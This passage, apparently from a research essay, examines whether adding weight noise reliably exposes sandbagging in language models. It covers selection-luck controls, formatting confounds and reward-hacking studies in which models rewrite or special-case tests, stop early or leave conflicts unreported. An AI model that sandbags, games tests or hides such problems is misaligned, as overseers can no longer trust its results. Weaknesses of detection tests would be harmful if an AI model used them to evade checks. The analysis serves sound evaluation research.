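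Jang and colleagues count the early collapse as a sign of the hidden underperformance, but it is weak support for the noise test. The two scores were close at low noise, so there was little suppressed performance to restore. An auditor who didn't know about the tag would have seen a score that fell as noise increased, as an honest model's does. They also take the collapse to mean that the suppressed skill was more fragile than the model's normal skill, but the test works only if the suppression is more fragile than the skill it hides. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that a model making useless searches gets less help from its tool, so less noise is enough to make it fail.

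### Why the coding model responded

The coding model and the models in the auditing game differed in several ways, so any explanation for the stronger response is partly guesswork. The simplest difference is that the coding model had more room to improve. It could have more than tripled its score, while Cedar could have gained only about 20% on BIG-Bench Hard.

The placement of the noise may also matter, but noise can work on a trained model without being aimed at an adapter. Tice and colleagues also used random LoRA adapters on their two 7-billion-parameter password-locked models, and reported ratios of 5.0 and 3.12 between scores with and without noise. Trained-in underperformance can therefore give a strong signal. These high ratios also depend on low starting scores, since a ratio of 5.0 is possible only if the model scored 20% or less without noise. The model with the ratio of 3.12 was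 answering four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Unless noise raised its score to at least 78%, it started below that level, and some of its gain may have been a return to guessing.

The models also differed in how they failed. Before writing any code, the coding model stated in its private reasoning that it would fail on purpose. If noise stopped it from writing that one sentence, it might solve the task as usual, much as the small Qwen model recovered when noise made it start reasoning instead of guessing. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model directly, without first stating a decision. Noise may have had to disrupt that imitation throughout the answer, which would do more damage to Cedar's ability to do the task.

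The coding model also failed only when a particular import was present, so noise could have helped by disrupting its detection of that cue. Cedar failed by default and needed a password to do well, so it had no cue for failure that noise could disrupt. A coding agent that cuts corners on all long tasks is more like Cedar in this respect.

Jang and colleagues call the success of their detection methods "encouraging but expected". Their models reason openly about underperforming, and they learned to underperform through narrow fine-tuning. Changes to the weights can easily disturb behaviour learned this way. If an agent learned to cut corners through long reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, the habit would probably be harder to separate from its skills. The auditing game has a related limitation, because its researchers suspect that Cedar and Oak learned something like a reflex, without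 understanding that they were holding back. That would place them somewhere between an innocently underelicited model and a scheming one.

A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Someone could merge the coding model's adapter into its main weights, add noise to all of them, and rerun BigCodeBench with and without the trigger. If the rise disappeared, the original result probably depended on aiming the noise at the adapter. If it remained, comparing the private reasoning in the noisy runs that passed and those that failed could show whether the passing runs had lost the announcement. Jang and colleagues have published their models' weights and code, so nobody would need to train a new model.

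## Why noise can raise an honest model's score

A rise under noise is evidence of a hidden skill only if the same noise would not have raised the score of a model that has no hidden skill. But in earlier results, noise multiplied one standard model's score by 1.143, and it often raised Cedar's and Oak's scores after a password had unlocked them. Some of these gains may be luck, since the evaluator reports the best of many runs. Others may be real, because some random changes to a model's weights improve its performance on a task. An evaluator needs separate controls for luck and for real gains.

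### The best of 500 runs

Suppose an honest model has a true score of 60%, and noise does nothing to its ability. An evaluator tests it on 100 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The full sweep described earlier produces 500 scores, and the highest of 500 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 60 + 3.04 × 4.9, or about 75%. That gives an improvement ratio of 1.25 with no real gain, well above the earlier cut-off of 1.16.

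For a true score p, n questions and 500 runs, the expected ratio from luck alone is roughly

φ ≈ 1 + 3.04 × √((1 − p) / (p n)).

With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.08. Reducing the number of runs helps much less, because the best of 100 runs would still score about 72% on average. A low starting score makes the problem worse. A model with a true score of 20% on 100 questions would reach a ratio of about 1.6 by luck, which matters for an agent that seldom does honest work.

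These figures overstate the effect because they treat the 500 runs as independent. All the runs use the same questions, and a question far too hard for the model stays too hard in every run. Suppose the model always gets 50 of the 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its average score is still 60%, but the standard deviation between runs is only 2.2 points. The expected best score is then about 67%, a ratio of 1.11. Runs at high noise levels are also unlikely to produce the best score, because the noise has damaged the model.

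### How much of the gain survives on new questions

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues provide real data on this in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026). They wanted a more efficient way to search for useful weight changes and used random noise as a comparison. In each run, they made 200 or 1,000 noisy variants of a small Qwen2.5 model, picked the one that scored best on 200 selection questions, and tested it once on new questions. The figures below are averages over five such runs. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

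| Model and task | Variants tried | Selection questions: original → best variant | Ratio | New questions: original → same variant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, MATH-500 | 200 | 37.0% → 42.8% | 1.16 | 30.7% → 29.5% | 0.96 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1,000 | 58.0% → 63.3% | 1.09 | 41.0% → 39.8% | 0.97 |
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 1,000 | 57.1% → 61.4% | 1.08 | 43.8% → 44.0% | 1.00 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1,000 | 72.0% → 79.3% | 1.10 | 61.5% → 66.1% | 1.08 |

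In the top three rows, the whole gain disappeared on new questions. If the runs had been independent, luck alone would have produced gains of 9 to 11 points on the selection questions. The actual gains were 4 to 6 points, so the shared questions seem to have roughly halved the effect. The remaining effect still raised the smallest model's ratio on MATH-500 to 1.16.

Cendra and colleagues call this the winner's curse, meaning that the candidate with the highest measured score was usually also lucky. In one of their guided searches on GSM8K, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88% among the top candidates, while scores on two other sets of questions stayed flat.

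The remedy is to choose the seed and noise level on one set of tasks and score the resulting model on another. The original model must also run on the second set, because the two sets may differ in difficulty, as they clearly do in the table. A larger selection set also improves the choice. When Cendra and colleagues increased theirs from 200 to 1,000 questions, the accuracy of the chosen model rose by about 2.5 points in both their worst and their best run.

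Some gains remain even when new questions remove the luck. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model kept 4.6 points of its 7.3-point gain. No one is known to have trained this model to hold back on arithmetic, so something else must explain why random noise raised its score.

### Better models close to the original

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that a large pretrained model has many slightly altered versions of itself nearby, and that a good share of them are better than the original at any given task. They measure this with the solution density,

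δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where s is the score on a task, θ is the model's original weights and m is a margin. The density is the chance that one random draw of noise will raise the score by at least m. They set σ to 0.005, which is in the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues searched for sandbagging.

Researchers made 500 noisy versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, none of the versions of the smallest model matched or beat the original, but 64% of the versions of the largest did. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

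These percentages include ties, so they are easy to overinterpret. If noise neither helped nor harmed, small random fluctuations would leave about half the versions at or above the original's score. Much of the climb from 0% to 64% may therefore only mean that larger models withstand this amount of noise. However, the density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required an improvement of five points, which harmless fluctuation explains less convincingly.

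They also found that the improved versions tended to be specialists. When they ranked 500 noisy versions on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, those that did well on one task often did poorly on others. The rankings agreed less in larger models. Luck would also make the rankings disagree, so this is weaker evidence for specialists than it may seem. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't expect an ordinary gain on one task to carry over to another.

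### Gains from tidier answers

Some of the improvement comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. GSM8K's strict checker counts a correct final answer as wrong unless it follows a particular marker. Gan and Isola broke down the gains of a 3B model on the 1,319 test problems, using 50 noisy versions that voted on each answer. The vote scored 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. The vote lost 0.7 points on problems the original had solved and formatted correctly.

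By these figures, the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, and the ratio was 1.55. If the checker had accepted correct answers in any format, the original would have scored about 75%, and the ratio would have been 1.15. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from the choice of checker.

Gan and Isola concluded that sandbagging could not explain their results. Their best evidence is OLMo-3-7B, a base model whose developers have published its training data and code, so anyone can check that they didn't train it to underperform. The 50-model vote raised its score on MATH-500 from 31.3% to 59.3%, and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 29.1% to 40.5%. This is good evidence against deliberate sandbagging. The gains are compatible with underelicitation, which is likely in a base model not trained to follow instructions.

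The MBPP result has another weakness as evidence about honest coding. Gan and Isola's prompt shows the model the tests its code must pass. A noisy version of the model that special-cased those tests would have counted as an improvement.

### One noisy model or fifty

Most of the gains in *Neural Thickets* come from voting. Gan and Isola usually drew 5,000 noisy versions of a model, kept the 50 that did best on 200 training questions, and took the majority answer. Voting can raise the score a lot even if no single noisy model is better than the original. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many wrong values, 50 votes will nearly always pick the right one. The sandbagging test scores each noisy model separately, so only the gains of single models are relevant to it.

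Those gains are smaller. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 43.2%, the best single version 48.5% and the 50-model vote 59.7%. On GSM8K, the scores were 58.8%, 67.9% and 76.4%. The best single versions therefore scored 1.12 and 1.15 times as high as the original, close to the highest ratio that Tice and colleagues found in a standard model. Selection luck can't explain these gains, because the versions were chosen using different questions, but better formatting may account for part of them.

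Other attempts produced smaller gains. With fewer noisy variants to choose from, Cendra and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.08 on GSM8K and no gain on MATH-500. On Countdown, random noise raised the 1.5B model from 12.2% to 14.6% on new questions and the 3B model from 15.5% to 18.9%, ratios of about 1.2. These gains are only slightly larger than the spread between repeated runs.

An honest model can still reach a ratio of 2. On new Countdown questions, noise raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.35% to 6.8%, a ratio of about 19. The gain was only 6.5 percentage points, but the ratio is large because the original score was close to zero. For an agent that almost never produces an honest solution, an evaluator should report the gain in percentage points as well as the ratio.

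Cendra and colleagues also used their guided search to find one version of the 3B model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown problems, compared with the original's 15.5%. They did not find it again in later runs, even when they searched the same part of weight space, and random noise never produced anything as good. So a weight change can more than double an honest model's score, but a few hundred random draws are unlikely to find one that does.

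### Noise on the output alone

*Neural Thickets* suggests that adding noise to a model's weights can produce a better model. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, but showed that most of them can be achieved without changing the weights.

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in the simplest form of decoding it writes the token with the highest one. Dufour and colleagues left the model untouched and drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary. They added those same numbers to the scores at every step and for every question. If p(v) is the original probability of token v, the altered probability is

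p′(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(σ ε_v),

where ε_v is the random number for that token. At σ = 1, a token with a draw of +1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a draw of 0. One altered model might therefore favour "so" over "thus" throughout. These fixed preferences can be useful or harmful, and because they stay the same from question to question, an evaluator can choose the useful ones on one set and reuse them on another.

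With 50 such models voting, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise with the same number of candidates reached 74.7%. In a closer comparison that used Gan and Isola's own code, the two kinds of noise did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output noise did significantly better in three of the remaining six and significantly worse in the other three. Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote did about as well on the stronger models, which suggests that voting produced most of the gain.

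Their results for single models also point to selection luck. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's best noisy version gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new problems, the selected versions averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen versions 69.4%, and the original 67.7%, so selection added only 0.3 points over choosing at random.

One task shows how a score can rise without any gain in skill. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to sort chemical reactions into ten classes and got 6.3% right. With either kind of noise and a vote, it got 31.9%, about five times as high. A program that always named the most common class would also have scored 31.9%.

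Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two kinds of noise with a first-order approximation. If ℓ(θ) stands for the token scores of a model with weights θ, then for small σ

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε,

where J records how each token score responds to a small change in each weight. On this account, a little weight noise acts mainly by nudging the token scores. They tested the approximation by checking how often it predicted the new top token at places where weight noise had changed the model's choice. At σ = 0.001 it was right 90% of the time, but at 0.004 only 47%, and at 0.006 only 25%.

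The simple account therefore applies to the lowest noise levels in a sandbagging sweep. Ninety of the 100 levels that Tice and colleagues tried are above 0.001, and at many of them the noise probably has effects that the approximation doesn't capture. Dufour and colleagues also didn't test sandbagging models or any language model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they accept that larger models may show effects that output noise can't reproduce.

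### Why a random push can help

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a different explanation, in which noise can have a useful effect inside the network. They first compared a model's internal states before and after fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter, and found that training had shifted the states for almost every input in the same direction. Replacing the adapter's varying output with its average kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

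They then trained a much simpler "shift adapter", which adds a list of numbers to the model's residual stream after each layer. These numbers are the same for every input and position. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift adapter reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a LoRA adapter and 62.0% for the original models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter used about 40,000 trained numbers, while the LoRA adapter used 9.2 million.

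A constant shift is the same for every question, so any processing that varies by question must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the skill and that the shift only put it in a state where it used the skill. Their tests with made-up rules support this. A shift could teach the model to give the right answer when a simple readout of the original model's internal states could recover that answer, but not when the readout failed, as it did for counting vowels. A LoRA adapter still learned a little where the readout failed.

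Random weight noise also acts largely as a constant push. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, then adding noise E to that matrix changes the output by

Ez = Eμ + E(z − μ),

where μ is the average input. The term Eμ is the same for every question. When the inputs have a lot in common, it makes up most of the change. Gröger and colleagues measured this with untrained, random LoRA adapters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the change to each input had an average cosine of 0.84 with that adapter's average change.

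A random push will usually go the wrong way. The average cosine between random adapters and the trained shift was only 0.06, close to a right angle. But the direction doesn't have to be exact. For nine behaviours, such as answering in French or using bullet points, the typical shift kept at least half its effect when the researchers rotated it by up to 50 degrees. The wider this range is, the more likely random noise is to fall within it.

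To test this explanation, Gröger and colleagues made 300 noisy versions of each model, kept the 20 that scored highest on a selection set, and ran those 20 on held-out questions. On GSM8K, at least one selected version still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the selected versions did. The fraction is more informative than the count of 12 because, if any improvement counts, one of 20 versions can easily beat the original by luck.

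For the nine behaviours, random noise produced improvements in only eight of the 18 models. Within those eight, it improved none of the quarter of cases with the narrowest working regions and 17% of the cases with the widest. Width and success were moderately correlated (0.43), so width explains only part of the pattern.

Later training seems to widen these regions. Gröger and colleagues mapped the regions for ten behaviours in OLMo-2-7B at several stages of training. The region filled about 40% of the mapped area in the released base model and about 80% after instruction tuning. Coding agents go through a lot of this kind of training. If their working regions are similarly wide, noise could improve them by accident more often than it improves a base model, though nobody appears to have measured this for an agent.

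### How much noise should help an honest model

The noise test was originally based on the assumption that noise should never substantially help an honest model. For one noisy model scored on new questions, the gains above were mostly between zero and nine points, and the ratios were mostly below 1.25. These ratios are modest next to the ratio of about 2 in models told to sandbag, but at least as large as the average of 1.094 for sandbagging in the auditing game. A doubled score from a reasonable starting point is therefore still worth investigating, but a gain of 10% or 15% could easily come from an honest model.

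The premise is probably weakest for large models. The density Gan and Isola measured rose with model size up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size they measured, but most of the single-model gains come from models with 7 billion or fewer. Improvements could be more common in a large model without being bigger. They will also tend to be smaller on easy benchmarks than on long coding tasks, because easy benchmarks leave little room to improve.

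This also changes the prediction for an agent whose corner-cutting is a learned policy. Noise will still usually make its work worse, but a random change to its weights could happen to make it use its skills for honest work more often. Its honest-solution rate would then rise on new tasks even though nothing had been suppressing it. A rise is evidence of suppression only if it is larger or more frequent than those noise produces in comparable honest models.

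### Controls

An evaluator should start by splitting the tasks into two sets, choosing seeds and noise levels on the first and scoring them on the second. It is better to carry forward 20 seeds than one, as Gröger and colleagues did, and to report their average score on the new tasks. Picking the best of the 20 on the new tasks would bring back the winner's curse. If the noisy models do no better on average than the original on the new tasks, there is no rise in score to explain.

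Formatting is the easiest to check, because the evaluator can regrade saved outputs without rerunning any model. The lenient grader should accept a correct answer wherever it appears, and the evaluator must apply it to the original model's outputs as well as the noisy ones. It also helps to calculate what a model would score by always giving the same answer. In the chemistry task, noise only raised the model's score to that level.

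The evaluator can then repeat the sweep with noise on the token scores alone. The two kinds of noise use different scales, so the evaluator can match them by choosing the level of output noise that changes the model's top token about as often as the weight noise does. If only weight noise raises the score, the cause is more likely to lie in the model's internal processing. If both raise it equally, the result gives little evidence of a suppression mechanism, but it doesn't rule one out, because output noise could also stop a model from sandbagging. In the ARENA replication, a changed preference for a few tokens could easily have switched the small Qwen model from guessing to reasoning.

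The most important control is an honest model that goes through the same noise sweep on the same tasks. It should be similar to the suspect model in size, training and starting score, since all three affect how far noise can raise the score. Suppose the suspect rises from 60% to 72% on new tasks and the honest model from 60% to 66%. Suppression then explains at most about six points of the suspect's gain, and testing several honest models would show how much of that is ordinary variation.

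A good comparison model is hard to find. In the auditing game, deliberate and accidental shortfalls led to similar rises in score under noise. An honest model that already performs near its best will hardly improve under noise, so almost any suspect would look guilty beside it. The fairest comparison is with a model that falls short by a similar amount for a known innocent reason, such as an unhelpful prompt or an unfamiliar answer format. With openly documented models like OLMo, researchers can check that nobody trained the comparison model to hold back, but these models are much smaller than the ones behind leading coding agents.

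## Whether corner-cutting is a suppressed skill or the learned policy

A rise in performance under noise should be more convincing evidence of suppression if suppression was already plausible before the test. Researchers have studied how models come to cheat on tests and, in less detail, why they stop work early. Most of their findings suggest that corner-cutting is a learned policy, although some would also fit suppression.

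### Cheating that depends on the prompt

The best evidence for suppression is that some models almost stop cheating when their instructions change. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the written task. One version changes a single expected value, so that a test might expect 3 where the right answer is 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects a different value. A program that follows the written task fails the altered tests, so a model whose program passes has cheated.

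On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the tasks under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict one. OpenAI's o3 went from more than 85% to 33%. Every prompt prohibited changes to the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass all of them, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Scores on the original, solvable problems did not differ statistically significantly between prompts.

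A few sentences in a prompt can't give a model a new skill, so GPT-5 must already have been able to behave honestly on these tasks, which means noticing the contradiction and reporting it. It was not holding back a better program, because no correct program can pass. A learned policy would also respond to the prompt, because training teaches models to act differently under different instructions. The drop to 1% shows that a prompt can easily stop nearly all the cheating, which fits a suppressed skill but doesn't rule out a learned policy.

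The prompt mattered much less on longer tasks. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in programs with many files, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues had more success with OpenAI's models when they let an agent end the run by asking for human help. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less.

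Some of the cheating seems to be a fallback. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that models cheat after their honest attempts fail. An agent that special-cases tests for this reason has no better solution that noise could reveal.

Work on models' internal states gives the suppression hypothesis some further support. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) finds a direction for hacking in a model's internal states, using the same averaging that Tan and colleagues used for underperformance. The direction makes hacking easy to detect, and limiting how far the state can move along it reduces hacking, even on written tasks very different from the coding tasks used to find it. Part of what drives hacking is therefore separable. This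 doesn't show that a skill is being blocked, because the shift-adapter experiments showed that adding a constant shift inside an honest network can also improve its work.

### Training that rewards a loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a project that began in the AI safety training programme MATS, shows that a model can learn to cut corners from reward alone. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer, but not that it could replace the real tests by writing its own run_tests().

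Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, about 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems failed the real tests but passed the model's own. Some of the model's replacement test functions checked nothing, and others checked only a few cases whose answers it had hard-coded. A copy trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

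In another 14% of cases, the trained model solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway, so replacing the tests had not blocked the skill in these answers. Late in some runs, such answers became rarer and plain hacks took their place. This happened because a correct program earns no more reward than a wrong one once the model has replaced the tests, so training stops favouring correct programs. The skill seems to fall out of use without anything in the network having to suppress it.

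In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed a similar displacement on the Countdown number puzzle, which they presented as a solution file and a test file. A model can find a valid equation, or it can edit a file so that the test passes without one. Because a program can check the arithmetic exactly, they could track real success separately from the reward.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. The model had produced these hacks unprompted, sometimes when it could not find an answer. After this fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the problems. Honest solving fell as hacking rose, and the researchers conclude that hacking competes with real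 reasoning and displaces it. When they removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked and solved about 78% of the problems.

The habit also spread to ordinary coding problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, an AI judge classed 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating before training and 38% after. The trained model special-cased the tests by hard-coding their visible values, which nobody had set out to teach it. On the puzzle, it had learned a different trick, overriding the checking function. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish such hacking from sandbagging because hacking needs only a loophole and no hidden agenda.

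Low honest scores after such training fit either explanation. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, hacked 99.9% of the time after training with a loophole and solved only 1.2% of its LeetCode problems. Llama-3.2-3B hacked 78.9% of the time and solved 1.9%. A model that had stopped using its coding skill would score this badly, but so would one whose skill was intact but almost completely suppressed. A noise test might help distinguish the two, because the honest score has so much room to rise.

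### Which models pick up the habit

The open research group EleutherAI found hacking harder to induce. For *Investigating reward hacking*, its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type fools its own faulty checker but should not fool a secure checker that they also built. The exploits range from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs that the checker uses to compute the expected answers. Each problem includes hints that make it possible in principle to work out the exploit.

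When trained on this set with reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. That gap overstated the hacking, because some programs that were genuine attempts but had bugs passed a faulty checker with too few tests.

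The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

The Qwen model could find new hacks about as well as GPT-OSS, but it used fewer than one in seven of them unless asked. If hacking were the skill under evaluation, that gap would look like sandbagging, yet nobody had trained Qwen to hide the skill. A large gap between what a model can do and what it does by default can therefore arise without deliberate suppression. The same may be true when a coding agent does honest work only on request.

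EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. The much smaller Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training* learned to hack quickly, but every problem had the same simple loophole, so it had little need to generalise. With 26 exploit types, a trick that earns a reward on one problem will often fail on the next. How readily an agent learns to cut corners may therefore depend as much on how uniform its training loopholes were as on the model family.

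### What stopped the habit from forming

*Steering RL Training* also compared ways to prevent hacking, with three runs for most of them. A monitor judged each answer during training. Flagged answers either received a reward penalty or were screened out, so that they had no effect on the weights.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near 0% and screening held it to 0.9%. Both versions also solved more problems than the model trained without a loophole, which surprised the experimenters. Screening removed every full hack from the training signal, but hacking still rose slightly. The model was still rewarded for correct answers that also replaced the tests, so training could still reinforce replacing them.

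Results were less consistent with imperfect monitors. When the penalty relied on a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average hacking rate was 15%, because one run learned to hack. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states, was right only 80% of the time during training, but the penalty based on it brought hacking to 0%. The experimenters suggest that the probe may have detected something that precedes a hack. If so, the hacking had an identifiable internal source, as the suppression hypothesis would require, but that source could equally be the first step of a learned routine. An AI judge that was right about half the time still gave some protection when they used it for penalties, though the model's coding got worse. When they used the judge for screening, two of the three runs learned to hack.

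They also tried inoculation prompting, which aims to tie hacking to the prompt by encouraging it there during training and removing the encouragement afterwards. This worked in some runs, but in others the agent hacked almost as much without the encouragement. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the method nearly eliminated hacking at test time but lowered honest performance for part of the training. The same recipe can evidently tie hacking to the prompt in one run and produce a general habit in another, so a noise result from one agent may not hold even for another copy trained in the same way.

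### Is a lazy agent suppressing anything?

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes, all outside the model's weights, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the interface seem frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, so the agent lost track of why it had made its edits. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. A later evaluation found that this instruction lowered performance by 3%.

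Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. An agent at medium effort can do better work at high effort, but a user or product team has chosen the lower setting, and the model isn't hiding anything. Noise might make such an agent reason for longer and so finish more of its work. An evaluator can get the same improvement more reliably by raising the setting, and should do that first.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presents evidence that a model plans roughly how long to reason before it begins. The plan corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state and works by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning. Moving the state along this direction changes the length of the reasoning. The mechanism seems to adjust reasoning length rather than block longer reasoning, so random noise could make the reasoning either longer or shorter.

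Developers often set the dial lower on purpose, by rewarding short answers. In a common scheme that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL, where γ is a small penalty per token. If p(L) is the chance of being right after L tokens, the expected reward is

p(L) × (1 − γL),

and it is highest where

p′/p = γ / (1 − γL).

The right-hand side is positive, so p is still rising at that length. A model that fits this reward perfectly will therefore stop while further reasoning would still improve its answers. For example, if γ = 0.0001 and a model is right 60% of the time after 1,000 tokens, its expected reward is 0.54. Continuing to 2,000 tokens raises the expected reward only if accuracy rises above 67.5%, so a gain of five points isn't enough. The model could be more accurate if it reasoned longer, but training has made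 stopping the better choice, so no separate mechanism has to block the longer answer.

Experiments fit this account. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters could apparently answer easy arithmetic problems correctly with 90% less reasoning, but accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters mainly on questions that a Qwen3 model gets right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was near the average length of the model's correct answers, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. These experiments tested reasoning on separate questions, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent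 that skips files.

Early stopping on long tasks looks more like suppression when a particular cue triggers it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, which engineers call "context anxiety". Condensing the earlier conversation was not enough to fix this, so the engineers had to restart the model with a handover note. The same weights did fuller work in a fresh context, much as a password-locked model does better when given its password. But it is also reasonable to wrap up a task as space runs out, and Sonnet 4.5 may simply have learned to do so too early.

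### Fragile does not mean deliberate

Even if noise reduces an agent's corner-cutting by more than it improves comparable honest models, this doesn't establish that the agent was cutting corners deliberately. The test measures how easily a behaviour can be disrupted, which doesn't tell us whether an aim helps to produce it.

Jang and colleagues trained two versions of their coding model to fail on cue, one for 40 steps and the other for 180, using examples that included private reasoning about how to fail. When they tried to undo the failure with reinforcement learning, the 40-step version recovered to two or three times its initial score, while the 180-step version barely improved. The two versions had the same plan to underperform and differed only in the amount of training. About 100 steps of fine-tuning on good solutions undid the failure even in the 180-step version, so a behaviour's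 robustness also depends on what is used to disrupt it.

The table gives an example for each combination of intent and fragility.

| Behaviour | Sign of intent | Disturbance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large scores badly after reading that low scores bring a benefit | Probably deliberate | Weight noise | Fragile: its best score rises from 66.6% to 100% |
| The strongly locked coding model writes faulty programs on cue | Its training examples plan the failure | Reinforcement learning for correct code | Robust: its score hardly moves |
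| A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model puts correct answers in the wrong format | None | Weight noise, with 50 versions voting | Fragile: correct formatting adds 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B edits the tests in the Countdown puzzle | None needed | Random choice among likely tokens | Fairly robust: hacking falls from 96.3% to 85.0% |

The formatting example shows that a behavior isn't necessarily deliberate just because noise removes it, since nobody thinks the Qwen model was misplacing its answers on purpose. A coding agent could have an equally shallow habit of ending its turn after writing a summary.

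The two robust examples involve disturbances other than weight noise, so they don't show how these habits would respond to it. Noise partly broke the lock on the coding model that Jang and colleagues tested, so noise can still weaken a behaviour that survives reinforcement learning. However, a deeply trained intention may have no weak point, so a flat noise curve would not rule out deliberate corner-cutting.

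Evidence about intent has to come from other sources and is often hard to interpret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) examines 681 runs in which agents took shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. In 59.3% of them, the agent's own text identified the shortcut or questioned the method. But in 42.7% of all the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that reports a trick as an achievement knows what it did, but may not have recognised it as cheating.

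Concealment would be stronger evidence, but an agent that fails to report a problem is not necessarily hiding it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents impossible coding tasks and told them not to modify the test file. Only 72 of 264 cheating episodes, or 27%, ended with a clear explanation of the conflict to the user. The rest could include both attempts to hide the problem and careless reports. Agents were somewhat more likely to cheat under pressure. The models' earlier answers to dilemmas about taking shortcuts did not reliably predict their cheating, but the comparison covered only 15 combinations of model and pressure level.

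Asking a model about its motives can also produce the answer the question assumes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes questions about laziness in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". A model that continues this sentence has to supply a reason whether or not it has one. Its answer would be more informative if models known to be diligent answered differently.

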